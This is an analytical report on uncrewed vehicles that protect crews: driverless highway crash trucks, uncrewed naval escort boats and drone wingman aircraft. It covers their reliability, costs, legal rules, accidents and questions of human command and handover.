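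Restarting it is harder. The operator can clear some stops from the console, such as those caused by a bit of debris. But after a long GPS loss, the two trucks have to line up and roll out again, and someone has to reset the system in the follower's cab.

Missouri's crews, with a driver aboard the follower, needed little more than a minute on average to get the system working again in the two shifts where it recovered. If the follower were empty, the leader would have to drive to the next exit, turn round and come back. For a follower stopped halfway between two interchanges four miles apart, the leader would drive two miles forward, four miles back and two miles forward again, which takes eight minutes at 60 mph. During that time, the follower would stand in the road and the crew would have no shield.

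Someone then has to walk to the follower to restart it, even though the truck is driverless because its position is so dangerous. Operators in Colorado raised this concern, and California's transportation department wanted to know whether the leader could restart the follower remotely. Missouri's operators asked for a remote reset. A separate system that Virginia Tech developed with the state and industry partners partly solves this problem by letting a person drive the follower with a joystick from up to 1,600 feet away.

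The crew can therefore always take away the truck's permission to move, but may have to go back into danger to restore it. A remote reset seems the most valuable improvement for driverless operation, although the operator would also need enough cameras to check that the road around the truck is clear.

### Why the benefit-cost ratio is below one

Missouri's economic model estimates how many injuries one driverless truck would prevent. The state's crash trucks took an average of 44 hits a year, with about 0.42 injured workers per hit. About 58% of hits involved the last truck in a moving work zone, which is the one the follower replaces. The model spreads these hits evenly over 250 moving work zones:

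44 × 0.582 ÷ 250 = 0.102 hits per truck per year

On average, then, a truck is hit about once in ten years, which is also the assumed life of the system. At $631,087 per injured worker, it saves:

0.102 × 0.42 × $631,087 ≈ $27,200 a year

The published benefit is $30,326. The 11% difference apparently comes from treating ten years of benefits as a lump sum received at the start. The model also counts the one-off training cost every year. The yearly cost is $36,443, most of it for the $298,245 conversion, so the published benefit gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.83. Correcting both errors lowers the ratio to about 0.79, so costs still exceed benefits.

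The value of an injury is the least certain input. Deaths account for about 63% of that value, although they are only about 3% of the assumed injuries. The model's 3% figure comes from Missouri road crashes in general, not from crashes into attenuators, which may be more or less deadly.

The model also assumes an empty cab. As long as a driver sits in the follower, the state pays for the system and still exposes the driver to the crash. Other studies found ratios close to Missouri's, 0.76 in Florida and 1.01 in Ohio, and Tian and colleagues also calculated a ratio below one for Indiana.

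Brown and colleagues expected prices to fall as states bought more units, and calculated that the project would break even at a conversion cost of $243,304. The Denver Gazette reported a cost of about $1 million per truck in 2025, excluding the vehicle and the crash cushion. That figure may include more than Missouri's did, but if the two are comparable, the ratio drops to about 0.26.

### Why Minnesota, Indiana and Colorado reached different verdicts

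The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Project Summary* (March 2025) concluded, after four summers of tests in real work zones, that the first-generation equipment was not reliable enough to try without a safety driver. The system could handle simple following but had trouble with starting, relocating and finishing a job. The department expects to need both new crew procedures and more capable software.

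Many of the failures had little to do with self-driving. Minnesota installed the equipment on snowplough trucks, and the trucks' vibration broke parts of it. Batteries failed, and the trucks broke down. At first, regular maintenance crews tested the system alongside their normal work. They had no authority to fix problems and often did not report them to anyone who could. Dedicated staff in later seasons ran the system for far more hours, which suggests that some of the early trouble was organisational.

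Tian and colleagues report "normal operation" 96.62% of the time on public roads in Indiana, but this figure includes time when the follower truck was idle, paused or in some kinds of automatic stop. In Missouri's logs from the same type of system, "idle" means a person is controlling the truck by hand. Over the same ten test days in Indiana, the follower was driving itself in its normal running state for an average of about 74% of the time. Some idle time is unavoidable because crews have to wait and set up, so the 74% doesn't measure reliability either. It also leaves out the crack-sealing work, where the system failed completely.

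Indiana tested for five weeks and always had a safety operator in the follower, so an error caused only a short interruption. Minnesota asked whether it could remove the operator. When the truck is empty, the same error means sending someone back along the highway, so the two states can judge the same machine differently and both be right.

Workers in Indiana seem to have noticed the system's weak points, rating its ability to pass under a bridge at 2.21 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for its automatic stop. The group with more days of experience gave higher ratings on most questions.

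Colorado runs the follower with nobody inside by choosing easy conditions. The state started on roads with fewer than 2,500 vehicles a day and later raised the limit to 5,000, although research reviewed by Brown and colleagues put the workable maximum for multilane highways at 40,000. Roads & Bridges' *Colorado Deploys Self-Driving Crash Trucks to Protect Highway Workers* (2025) reports that the trucks still only accompanied line-painting crews, whose steady movement suits them best. Colorado wants to add mowing, sweeping and pothole patching, which would move it towards the jobs that Tennessee found difficult.

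Quiet roads have fewer overhead signs and bridges to block GPS, and fewer drivers who might hit the truck. A stopped truck also causes less disruption there. Colorado has therefore shown that a driverless truck can do useful work, but mostly in places where the danger to a human driver was already lower. The state has three driverless trucks and nearly 200 conventional ones, according to Construction Owners' *Colorado Expands Autonomous Highway Safety Trucks* (2025). When Missouri's researchers interviewed the state, it was tracking hours and miles of use, which give little indication of how often the trucks fail.

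### State law

Several states' laws kept a person in the cab regardless of what the equipment could do. Indiana's rules required the safety operator during its tests. As of 2023, California and Minnesota needed new legislation before they could remove the driver. Pennsylvania had already passed a law that allows its transportation department and turnpike authority to run highly automated work-zone vehicles, though they can require a driver when the work zone is active.

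In early 2026, Virginia legislators were considering a pilot programme for driverless attenuator trucks. Mountain Media News' *Virginia lawmakers explore autonomous technology for transportation* describes a bill that would first require each truck to pass tests and get the transportation department's approval. The department would then report to the legislature every year. The bill's supporters said that Virginia's crash trucks were hit an average of 77 times a year and that more than 50 operators had been injured since 2020.

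These laws determine whether the technology has any safety benefit beyond making the driver's job easier. A state that strictly requires a driver cannot gather evidence about unoccupied trucks on its own public roads, and without that evidence legislators have little reason to change the rule. A limited pilot with annual reports, as Virginia's bill proposes, is a sensible way to gather it.

### Trucks that can either lead or follow

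Minnesota's suggestions for a next generation include a universal truck that could serve as either leader or follower. The department would build the equipment into the truck from the start instead of adding it later.

The main advantage of universal trucks, which can either lead or follow, is that a breakdown would disrupt less work. If a depot has two leaders and two followers and both leaders are in the workshop, the followers can't do driverless work unless one of them can lead the other. This flexibility matters in Minnesota because its trucks plough snow in winter, so the department had to remove the system from service each autumn and recommission it in spring.

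Universal trucks would also make this report's first kind of role reversal routine, since the same truck could lead one day and follow the next. The crew would have to be certain which truck was leading and which was following before anyone got out of a cab. The obvious safeguard is to allow the change only when both trucks are parked and to require a person to confirm it in each one. Minnesota has listed the universal truck only as a potential next step, so these details remain open.

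### The position in 2026

Driverless crash trucks are still rare. The Denver Gazette reported in September 2025 that Kratos counted 18 in the United States, and Construction Owners put the number at 15 two months later. These counts may include trucks with someone in the cab. North Dakota was one of four states that told Missouri's researchers they had implemented the system, but it still had an employee in the follower truck's seat.

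Ohio is among the newer states to test driverless crash trucks. Drivers hit its road crews 84 times in 2024 and 125 times in 2025, according to *Ohio testing autonomous 'crash trucks' to help protect road crews* (Ingles, 2026). Ingles also lists Minnesota among the states already using such trucks, but Minnesota's own assessment of them was less favourable than this suggests.

There appears to be no public report of a crash into a truck with an empty cab, but this is weak evidence of safety. At Missouri's average rate, 18 trucks in normal use would be hit about twice a year in total, and most of these trucks work far less than normal or on quieter roads. North Dakota had logged only 50 to 60 hours, including training, by the time of the Missouri study.

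Crashes into crewed trucks, by contrast, are well documented. The Trucker's *Work zone crash in Missouri involving big rig injures 3* describes one in which a tractor-trailer hit a stationary attenuator truck on Interstate 44 and injured the two workers inside. The attenuator absorbed much of the impact, and firefighters found the truck in the median. If the truck had been driverless, those two workers would not have been hurt, but the impact would still have moved the truck.

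*Impact Performance*, a project of a research fund that Colorado leads for several states, describes a driverless truck's response in an actual crash as unknown. A human driver who is still conscious can brake, but software with damaged sensors might stop the truck or try to continue along the trail towards the crew.

California simulated a rear impact, and the system kept working. Kratos had set the engine to shut off at 20 g, twenty times the acceleration of gravity, but the testers considered an impact that strong too dangerous to simulate. Ohio's tests at a facility in Marysville are meant to examine how the trucks perform in crashes.

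In 2021, Colorado held a tabletop exercise with police and other responders to rehearse the aftermath of a crash. A follow-up report recommended that the system keep recording data after an emergency stop. Otherwise, investigators could lose the record of what an unoccupied truck did in the seconds after impact.

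## Uncrewed boats that escort crewed vessels

Uncrewed escorts at sea have mostly worked as lookouts so far, because a ship can meet danger from any side, while a crash truck faces it only from the traffic behind.

In June 2026 the US Army reported an exercise in the Philippines in which one of its supply vessels carried Philippine troops and armoured vehicles more than 260 miles to the port of Casiguran. For about the last six miles, a swarm of small autonomous boats spread out across the sound ahead of it. According to the Army's own account, *Salaknib 2026* (Warren, 2026), the boats steered themselves, used onboard sensors to look for possible threats and reported to people on shore in near real time.

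In army doctrine, this was a screen, not a guard. Warren does not describe any boat blocking, chasing or shooting at anything, or mention any real threat that the boats found. An industry representative quoted in the account says the boats can "find, fix, target, kill, and confirm", but the operation as described used only the abilities at the beginning of that list.

Soldiers from an intelligence battalion operated the escort boats, and the ship's crew did not command them. The boats' reports went ashore, so if a boat had spotted an attacker, someone there would probably have had to warn the ship. At an assumed speed of 10 knots, the ship would have travelled about 300 metres for each minute the warning took. The operators had little need to guess the crew's intentions, though, because the ship was heading up one sound to one port.

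*HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026) describes a more aggressive escort. Its account is based on an interview with Paul Lwin, who heads the company that makes the boats, and a video from him. Six 14-foot uncrewed boats surrounded an Army vessel. When a "threat vessel" approached from ahead and to the left, the closest boat left the ring to meet it. The threat vessel turned away, the other boats re-formed, and the closest boat chased it as a "kamikaze". Lwin said the boats worked out how to protect the ship with "no humans in the loop".

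This is a manufacturer's account of a staged attack, and it does not make clear who decided that the approaching vessel was hostile. The boats have a top speed of 15 knots, so they can intercept a faster vessel only if they are already in its way. A speedboat doing 30 knots, for example, covers six nautical miles in 12 minutes.

### The towed boat that started its engine

People have to launch, tow, refuel and recover uncrewed boats. Military Times (2026) noted that photographs from the Philippine exercise appear to show soldiers wading into chest-deep water to recover one of the boats. A year before the exercise, a boat captain in California ended up in the water during this kind of work.

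On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The support boat's captain was rescued and declined medical attention, and the Navy asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

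A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said a preliminary investigation indicated that the boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. The spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that BlackSea Technologies had built the towed boat and that two uncrewed boats had collided in a separate test a few weeks after the towing accident. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it is compatible with the Navy's.

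It also fits the way the Navy equips these boats. BlackSea builds the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot boat that DefenseScoop's sources thought was involved. The Navy says it adds separately procured enclosures containing communications and computing equipment, and that both government and industry develop the autonomy software. A command to the engine may therefore pass through several suppliers' systems, each tracking the boat's state separately.

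The two accounts only partly show who could control the uncrewed boat. The captain could move it by pulling it, and someone or something else could move it by starting its engine. Neither account mentions a way for the captain to prevent that or to shut the engine off. Unlike a driver who shares a steering wheel with software, the captain could not feel the other party's input until the boat was already accelerating.

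We can only infer what each side assumed. The captain presumably did not expect the boat to move under its own power, since nobody would choose to tow one that might. If a person sent the command, that person probably believed that the boat was free to move, or that the command would go elsewhere or do nothing. If software sent it, the software evidently did not take the towline into account.

A towline makes this mistake especially dangerous. The line normally pulls on the towing boat from behind, but once the towed boat draws level or overtakes, the line can pull from the side and roll a small boat over in seconds. Tug crews call this girting. Neither account describes exactly how the support boat capsized, but a tow that accelerated past it would produce this sideways pull.

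The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures. A towing mode that rejects every engine command would give stronger protection than procedures. A switch on the hull that physically cuts off the engine, like the outside buttons on Missouri's crash trucks, would be better still, because it would work even when the software registers the wrong mode.

The captain was looking after a machine meant to keep sailors out of danger, an everyday reversal of protective roles. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, since a calm harbour is normally much safer than a contested strait, but any count of the people an uncrewed boat keeps out of danger should also account for those who handle it.

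### Escorts for carriers and supply ships

On 14 October 2026, acting US Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group had deployed with a large uncrewed vessel, the first carrier group to do so. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), citing a person familiar with the ship, identifies it as the Seahawk, which is 42 metres long and weighs 145 tons. Bloomberg reports that the group left San Diego in late September, whereas The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October.

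The carrier's new escort, the Seahawk, was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now. Cao invited his audience to imagine "having more guns out there", but if the Seahawk is still unarmed, it serves as a scout, like the small boats at Casiguran.

*US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in January that the Seahawk would join a carrier group and that the Navy was setting up three divisions to run such vessels. Several years earlier, the Navy's then chief had already set a goal of 2027 or 2028 for such a deployment, according to MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*.

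Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, reported in September that the Navy had ordered 30 more. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April, the Navy's head of robotic systems, Rebecca Gassler, spoke of about 70 vessels for roughly $6.2 billion, including upkeep over an assumed life of five years (*To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). That is about $89 million each, while MarineLink puts a destroyer at $2.5 billion, or 28 times as much.

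The boats could scout, screen, deceive or strike, depending on what the Navy loads onto them in shipping containers. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes the Navy's plans for larger uncrewed vessels that would carry weapons or sensors and work alongside crewed ships.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its defence ministry told Janes in April 2026 that it wanted trials to prove that an uncrewed vessel longer than 24 metres can be legally certified, operated safely and sailed "in consort with a crewed Royal Navy platform". The ministry aimed to have a demonstrator ready for trials in 2027. The project belongs to a programme for air defence at sea, so the eventual escort might carry missiles or radar for the warship beside it. Companies are offering the Royal Navy an uncrewed submarine hunter called the Type 92, but the navy has not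 yet set a requirement or a timetable for it.

Supply ships arguably need escorts more than carriers do. CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous commentator on the US Navy, points out in *Old & Busted* (2026) that many of them carry no weapons and that the Navy has too few destroyers and frigates to protect them. The proposed answer is a "Loyal Escort", an uncrewed vessel with weapons in containers that would stay with a supply ship. It would provide a basic defence for that ship, not for a whole area of sea. One candidate is Saronic's Marauder, which is 180 feet long and can carry 150 tonnes.

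Salamander concedes that the first version would be inadequate and that questions remain about sensors, communication, control, sustainment and the location of the people who approve the boat's actions. Salamander insists that these people be aboard the escorted ship or ships, not in a remote location.

The Navy could instead put the same containers on the supply ship. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, told the senators that the containerised equipment would also fit crewed ships. Using the supply ship would remove the need for a radio link and a second vessel. However, a separate escort can place its sensors and weapons further out, and an attacker may hit it instead of the supply ship, with its fuel and crew. These advantages matter most against threats that the escort can engage at a distance.

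Controlling the boats from the escorted ship also burdens that ship. MarineLink notes that every operator and technician aboard needs a bunk and food, and creates more work for others. Small boats may need few such people, since Lwin said that training soldiers to deploy and operate his took two days. An armed escort would surely need more, and supply ships don't have a warship's crew to draw on.

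### Fuel, repairs and boarders

The first practical objection is distance. According to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in October 2026 that the successes of uncrewed systems in Ukraine would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A boat travelling at 15 knots would take about two weeks to cover that distance.

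Small boats like those in the Philippines fit into shipping containers and can travel most of the way as cargo, but larger ones have to make the crossing themselves. In September the Navy released pictures of a destroyer practising refuelling with the Seahawk behind it. Refuelling this way should solve the fuel problem, but the destroyer has to move predictably with another vessel close behind, which is a poor position if a submarine is nearby.

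Breakdowns are harder to deal with on an uncrewed vessel because nobody is aboard to change a filter or patch a pipe. The Seahawk's designers tried to remove the need for people to do this work, and an executive at its builder said that every mechanical and electrical system aboard could run for months without maintenance or a crew. A Navy captain quoted in *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) expects squadrons in each region to maintain the vessels overseas, with contractors leading the heavier work.

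Neither reply helps much with a vessel that stops in mid-ocean. Its group can leave it behind, send people across to repair it, or tow it. Repairing or towing it puts sailors back into the kind of work that went wrong in California.

An enemy can also seize an uncrewed boat, and crewed warships may then have to recover it. In August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing a small uncrewed US sailing craft in the Persian Gulf and released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later, an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, with US destroyers close by.

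In 2022 the Navy replied that the craft held no sensitive information. A broader reply is that these vessels are supposed to be expendable. In a written answer quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet*, Caudle called the medium type "attritable", meaning that the Navy can reuse it but can also accept losing it. This argument is convincing for a craft with a few commercial cameras, but much less so for an $89 million vessel with missiles and coded radios, which a commander would be under pressure to defend or sink before anyone captured it.

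### If the controlling ship is lost

Trinque told the senators that crewed ships would ensure command and control of uncrewed ones "under the most challenging combat conditions". Those are also the conditions in which an enemy is most likely to sink the crewed ship. No senator asked who would control the uncrewed ships if that happened. Trinque described a chain of command in which squadrons of uncrewed vessels come under a group responsible for preparing them, but this does not settle who would direct a vessel minutes after it lost its controllers.

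A handover needs a second team in a different place, and the Navy has shown two places from which a successor could work. In a 2022 exercise near Hawaii, staff in California controlled two large uncrewed ships while two smaller ones each worked with a destroyer, according to C4ISRNET's *US Navy injects first of kind unmanned experiments into multinational exercise* (2022). C4ISRNET also reports that the Navy had teams both at the centre in San Diego and aboard another destroyer.

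More recent work has tended to place control on land. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) recounts how the Navy sank a retired frigate in autumn 2025 with air and surface drones launched from a single ship. Command centres on land coordinated the attack, so the people in charge would have remained in place even if the launching ship had sunk. DVIDS's *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* describes similar long-distance control during tests in Portugal.

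A shore centre depends on long-range communications, which an enemy can jam. Another ship in the group is closer, and naval custom already passes command to the next senior officer when a commander is lost. But controlling an uncrewed vessel takes more than rank. Before the first ship is hit, the second must already have the right console, valid codes, someone trained to use them and up-to-date knowledge of what the vessel is doing.

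If nobody takes over, the escort enters its fallback state. An aircraft that loses its link can fly to a set point and land, but a boat may be a week from the nearest friendly port. If it stops, it is easy to capture and a hazard to other ships. If it continues with its last order, it still gives the rest of a convoy some protection, which seems the best choice for a scout. An armed escort could do the same with its weapons locked, since the people who could authorize their use are gone.

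When a Loyal Escort protects a single supply ship, its controllers are aboard that ship. If the ship sinks, a new controller would have only survivors left to defend, which is a reason to give the escort a rescue role. In 2026 a US Navy Corsair, another small uncrewed boat, helped to rescue two Army aviators whose helicopter had gone down off Oman.

The link can also be cut deliberately, because ships under strict emission control stop transmitting so that an enemy cannot locate them. One of Salamander's readers asked how the scheme would work in that case. The ship could still listen, but a radio report from the escort might reveal both vessels' positions. The route and the response to each kind of threat would have to be set beforehand. If the ship then turned unexpectedly, the escort would have to detect the turn with its own sensors.

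### Collision rules with nobody aboard

The IMO's code for autonomous ships excludes warships, but the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea apply to naval vessels too. They assign most duties to the vessel, whoever or whatever steers it, so having no crew aboard gives a boat no priority. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. The other must hold its course and speed, but must also act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

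The rules make an exception for a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance such as an engine failure. Other power-driven vessels must keep clear of it. The term does not depend on whether anyone is aboard, so a working uncrewed boat is under command, but one whose software has frozen may not be.

Reuters revealed that two uncrewed boats collided during a Navy test in July 2025. One had stalled, and the other ran into its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes video of the moving boat arriving at high speed, riding up over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its way.

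If both boats had been working normally on crossing courses, the one that was hit would have had to give way, since the other was coming from its starboard side. Because it had stalled, that duty moved to the boat that was still running. But a stalled boat looks much like one that is about to move off. Stalled vessels must display two red lights at night or two black balls by day, but the rules exempt boats shorter than 12 metres, such as the GARC.

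A sailor at the helm would have steered around the stationary boat without working out who had right of way. The people running the test knew the boat had stalled, but the moving boat either never received that information or failed to act on it. After the crash, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. Reuters does not report that L3Harris's software caused the crash, and the company stood by its product.

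Keeping a lookout raises a different legal difficulty, because every vessel must do so "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other suitable means. On a strict reading, only a person can see and hear. On a more practical reading, cameras and microphones are acceptable if a person monitors them or if software does so at least as well. Britain plans to have its demonstrator legally certified, which should settle the question at least for that vessel.

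Escort work is the hardest to reconcile with these rules, because a boat that blocks an attacker deliberately creates the collision risk they exist to prevent. In Lwin's demonstration, the threat came from the ship's left. An ordinary motor vessel crossing from that side would have to give way to the ship, so one that kept coming might look hostile. But if the vessel were a trawler with its nets out, the ship would have to give way, and the trawler's crew would be right to hold their course even as a "kamikaze" boat approached them.

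## Uncrewed jets commanded from cockpits and other crewed aircraft

According to Stassis, the US Air Force wants 1,000 uncrewed jets to fly with its piloted fighters and wants 500 of these jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), ready for combat by 2032. A ship can assign a sailor to look after its escort boat, but a pilot commanding a CCA is often alone in a fighter and already busy flying it. The pilot also has less time, because a jet at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds, while an escort boat at 10 knots needs about 16 minutes.

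Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, reports that on 16 June 2026 the Air Force chose two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) for production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. They are based on the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A prototypes. A CCA costs roughly a third as much as a traditional fighter.

The proposed tasks protect pilots in different ways. A CCA with sensors can search ahead, so the fighter can stay further back and keep its own radar off. One with a jammer can jam enemy radar from closer than anyone would want to send a pilot. One with missiles can attack from the exposed position a piloted fighter would otherwise have to take.

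Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, also suggests using CCAs as "missile sinks" that draw enemy missiles. This could be a bad trade financially, because a CCA priced at a third of an $85 million fighter would cost about $28 million, far more than a typical air-to-air missile. Penney's stronger argument is that experienced pilots take years to replace, whereas a new CCA can have exactly the same software as the one it replaces.

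### From a tactical command to a manoeuvre

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, and software aboard the uncrewed jet turned them into manoeuvres. Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres the jet flew or which software it used. Other tests give a fairly good idea of how such an order gets from the pilot to the uncrewed jet.

In an October 2025 test, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for a CCA. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, the order went through an added computer to a radio in the fighter, then to a matching radio in the MQ-20. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told a 2026 conference covered by Aerospace America that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm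 that a target is hostile and authorise the shot.

Together, these accounts suggest the following sequence for an order to patrol an area:

| What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The pilot selects "patrol" and marks an area | Pilot |
| The fighter's radio sends the order | Nobody; this only passes it on |
| Mission software plans the route, height and speed | Software, within preset limits |
| Flight software moves the control surfaces and throttle | Software |
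| Sensors pick up another aircraft, and the CCA recommends an attack | Software |
| The pilot or another operator confirms that it is hostile and authorises a shot | Human |
| The CCA carries out the firing sequence | Software, within the limits of the authorisation |

The pilot never steers the CCA. Anduril engineer Tyler Gavin told the same conference that the company avoided treating its jet as a remotely piloted aircraft with a stick and throttle on the ground.

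Mission software and flight software are separate, and different companies can supply them. In February 2026, Anduril's flight software flew a YFQ-44A to its test area and handed control to Hivemind, a mission program from Shield AI. Hivemind performed a series of test tasks, then Anduril's mission software took over and repeated them. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with mission software from Collins that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*.

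This arrangement lets the Air Force replace a poor program without replacing the aircraft. But two programs may carry out "patrol here" differently, and a pilot used to one could misjudge the other. The cockpit display should therefore show which program is in control and what it is doing.

### What was real in the American tests

The Air Force, the Navy and their contractors have published six tests that show how far cockpit command has come:

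| Date | Source of the orders | Uncrewed aircraft | Simulated or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E, in flight | XQ-58A | Combat was a training scenario |
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot, in flight | One MQ-20 | The mission was hypothetical |
| December 2025 | Virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177As | Lead aircraft and both opponents simulated |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot, in flight | One MQ-20 | Attacks simulated, details undisclosed |
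| May 2026 | F-35 pilot, on the ground | One MQ-20, in flight | No combat reported |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot, in flight | One YFQ-44A | Combat simulated, manoeuvres undisclosed |

The XQ-58A test took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hodges writes in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the two pilots "each controlled two" of the uncrewed jets. Major Trent McMullen of Eglin's test squadron described an exercise in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58As, and said Eglin has two of these uncrewed jets. If both accounts refer to the same flights, the pilots probably shared the same two jets or took turns controlling them.

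The October 2025 flight was the first of its kind with an F-22, as far as General Atomics knew. Defense One (2025) reports that the company paid for it as part of a series meant to show "the art of the possible". General Atomics was competing for the CCA contract at the time, so it had an incentive to present the result favourably.

In the Navy's December 2025 test, the uncrewed aircraft were aerial targets, which crews normally use for shooting practice. They received orders from the virtual F/A-18 to defend set patrol positions and responded when simulated opponents tried to enter, according to Southern Maryland News Net. The test put the software in real aircraft, with real wind and flight controls. It did not show how the software performs when the lead pilot is under physical strain, and the news outlet does not report whether a person was flying the virtual jet.

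The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot changed an MQ-20 drone's waypoints, sent it on patrols and ordered simulated attacks. General Atomics' president said the drone could also use its own sensors to make independent decisions, but the company did not specify which ones.

Seck describes the May 2026 test as pairing an F-35 with an MQ-20 so that the fighter could control the drone. But the F-35 was parked, according to a General Atomics statement published by European Security & Defence (2026). The test showed that orders could reach an airborne drone beyond the horizon through a network of low-orbiting satellites, but it could not show whether a pilot can give those orders while flying.

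The October 2026 test was a larger step because it used a real CCA prototype and an F-22 in flight. But it involved only one YFQ-44A, and none of the published accounts of the six tests describes an uncrewed jet defending the fighter that commanded it.

### Australia's MQ-28 and the E-7A

Australia has come closer to testing that protective role. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, could partner with the E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar. The E-7A finds enemy aircraft at long range and directs friendly ones, which makes it a valuable target, and it cannot outmanoeuvre a fighter.

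Boeing announced in June 2025 that one operator aboard an airborne E-7A had controlled two real MQ-28s and a third, digital one against an airborne target. The company said the purpose was to support and protect the E-7A. The operator worked at a console in the cabin while other people flew the aircraft. This avoids the most obvious problem with cockpit command, which is that a pilot has to fly and direct the uncrewed jets at the same time, but it requires a large crewed aircraft close enough to stay in contact with them.

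In December 2025 an uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile over South Australia. According to Boeing, the MQ-28, an E-7A and a two-seat F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, the E-7A operator took custody of the MQ-28 and was responsible for safety and for overseeing the attack. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28 and supplied sensor data, which all three aircraft shared. The MQ-28 moved into position by itself and fired after receiving authorisation from the E-7A.

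The crew of the fighter closest to the MQ-28 therefore could not authorise it to fire. That makes sense if the E-7A's crew has a better picture of the whole battle and more time to study it. But the fighter's crew may be the first to see that something is wrong. A sensible division would let either crew stop an attack but only one authorise it. Boeing does not say in its public account whether the F/A-18F crew could stop the shot.

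Custody could change hands more often in a war. Penney quotes Tim Grayson, then an Air Force adviser, describing CCAs that one organisation launches and another aircraft later commands as new teams form. During each transfer, both crews, or neither, may believe they are in charge. A clear handover needs a request, an acceptance and a display in both aircraft showing who has custody. If the link fails during the handover, the first crew should keep custody until the second confirms.

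### The only published CCA crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, the Air Force reviewed the changes, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

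An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the controls. If the figures overstate how heavy the nose is, for example, the autopilot may pull up too hard. The published summary does not give the direction of the error or its cause. Such errors matter for an armed CCA because its weight and balance change whenever it burns fuel or releases a missile.

A pilot in a nearby fighter probably could not have saved the jet. Orders such as "patrol" and "go to this waypoint" cannot correct a faulty pitch command, and there is little time to send any order shortly after take-off. Giving pilots only tactical commands reduces their workload, but the aircraft must then rely on its own software in situations where a pilot aboard would take manual control.

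### How many uncrewed jets can a pilot command?

Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, has tried using a tablet to command a drone from a jet. He said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while thinking about where the drone was and what it would do next. John Clark, who then headed Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said a touch-based interface might be the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final design. A year later, Lockheed Martin (2025) promoted the October 2025 test as a step towards "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit".

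Using a tablet takes the pilot's eyes off the sky and at least one hand off the controls. Under high acceleration, even lifting an arm to the screen is hard. The Bashi interface is better understood as a program that runs on a tablet than as a replacement for the tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* presents the February 2026 test as a move away from the tablet to Bashi, but in the F-35 test three months later, the pilot used Bashi on a tablet.

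The Air Force has said little about the measured workload. Hodges credited the Eglin flight with reducing it, while McMullen said the main aim was to understand it, and neither gave a figure. The F-15E has a second seat for a weapons officer, so a good result there might not apply to the single-seat F-22 or F-35.

In an older simulator study, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The results also suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

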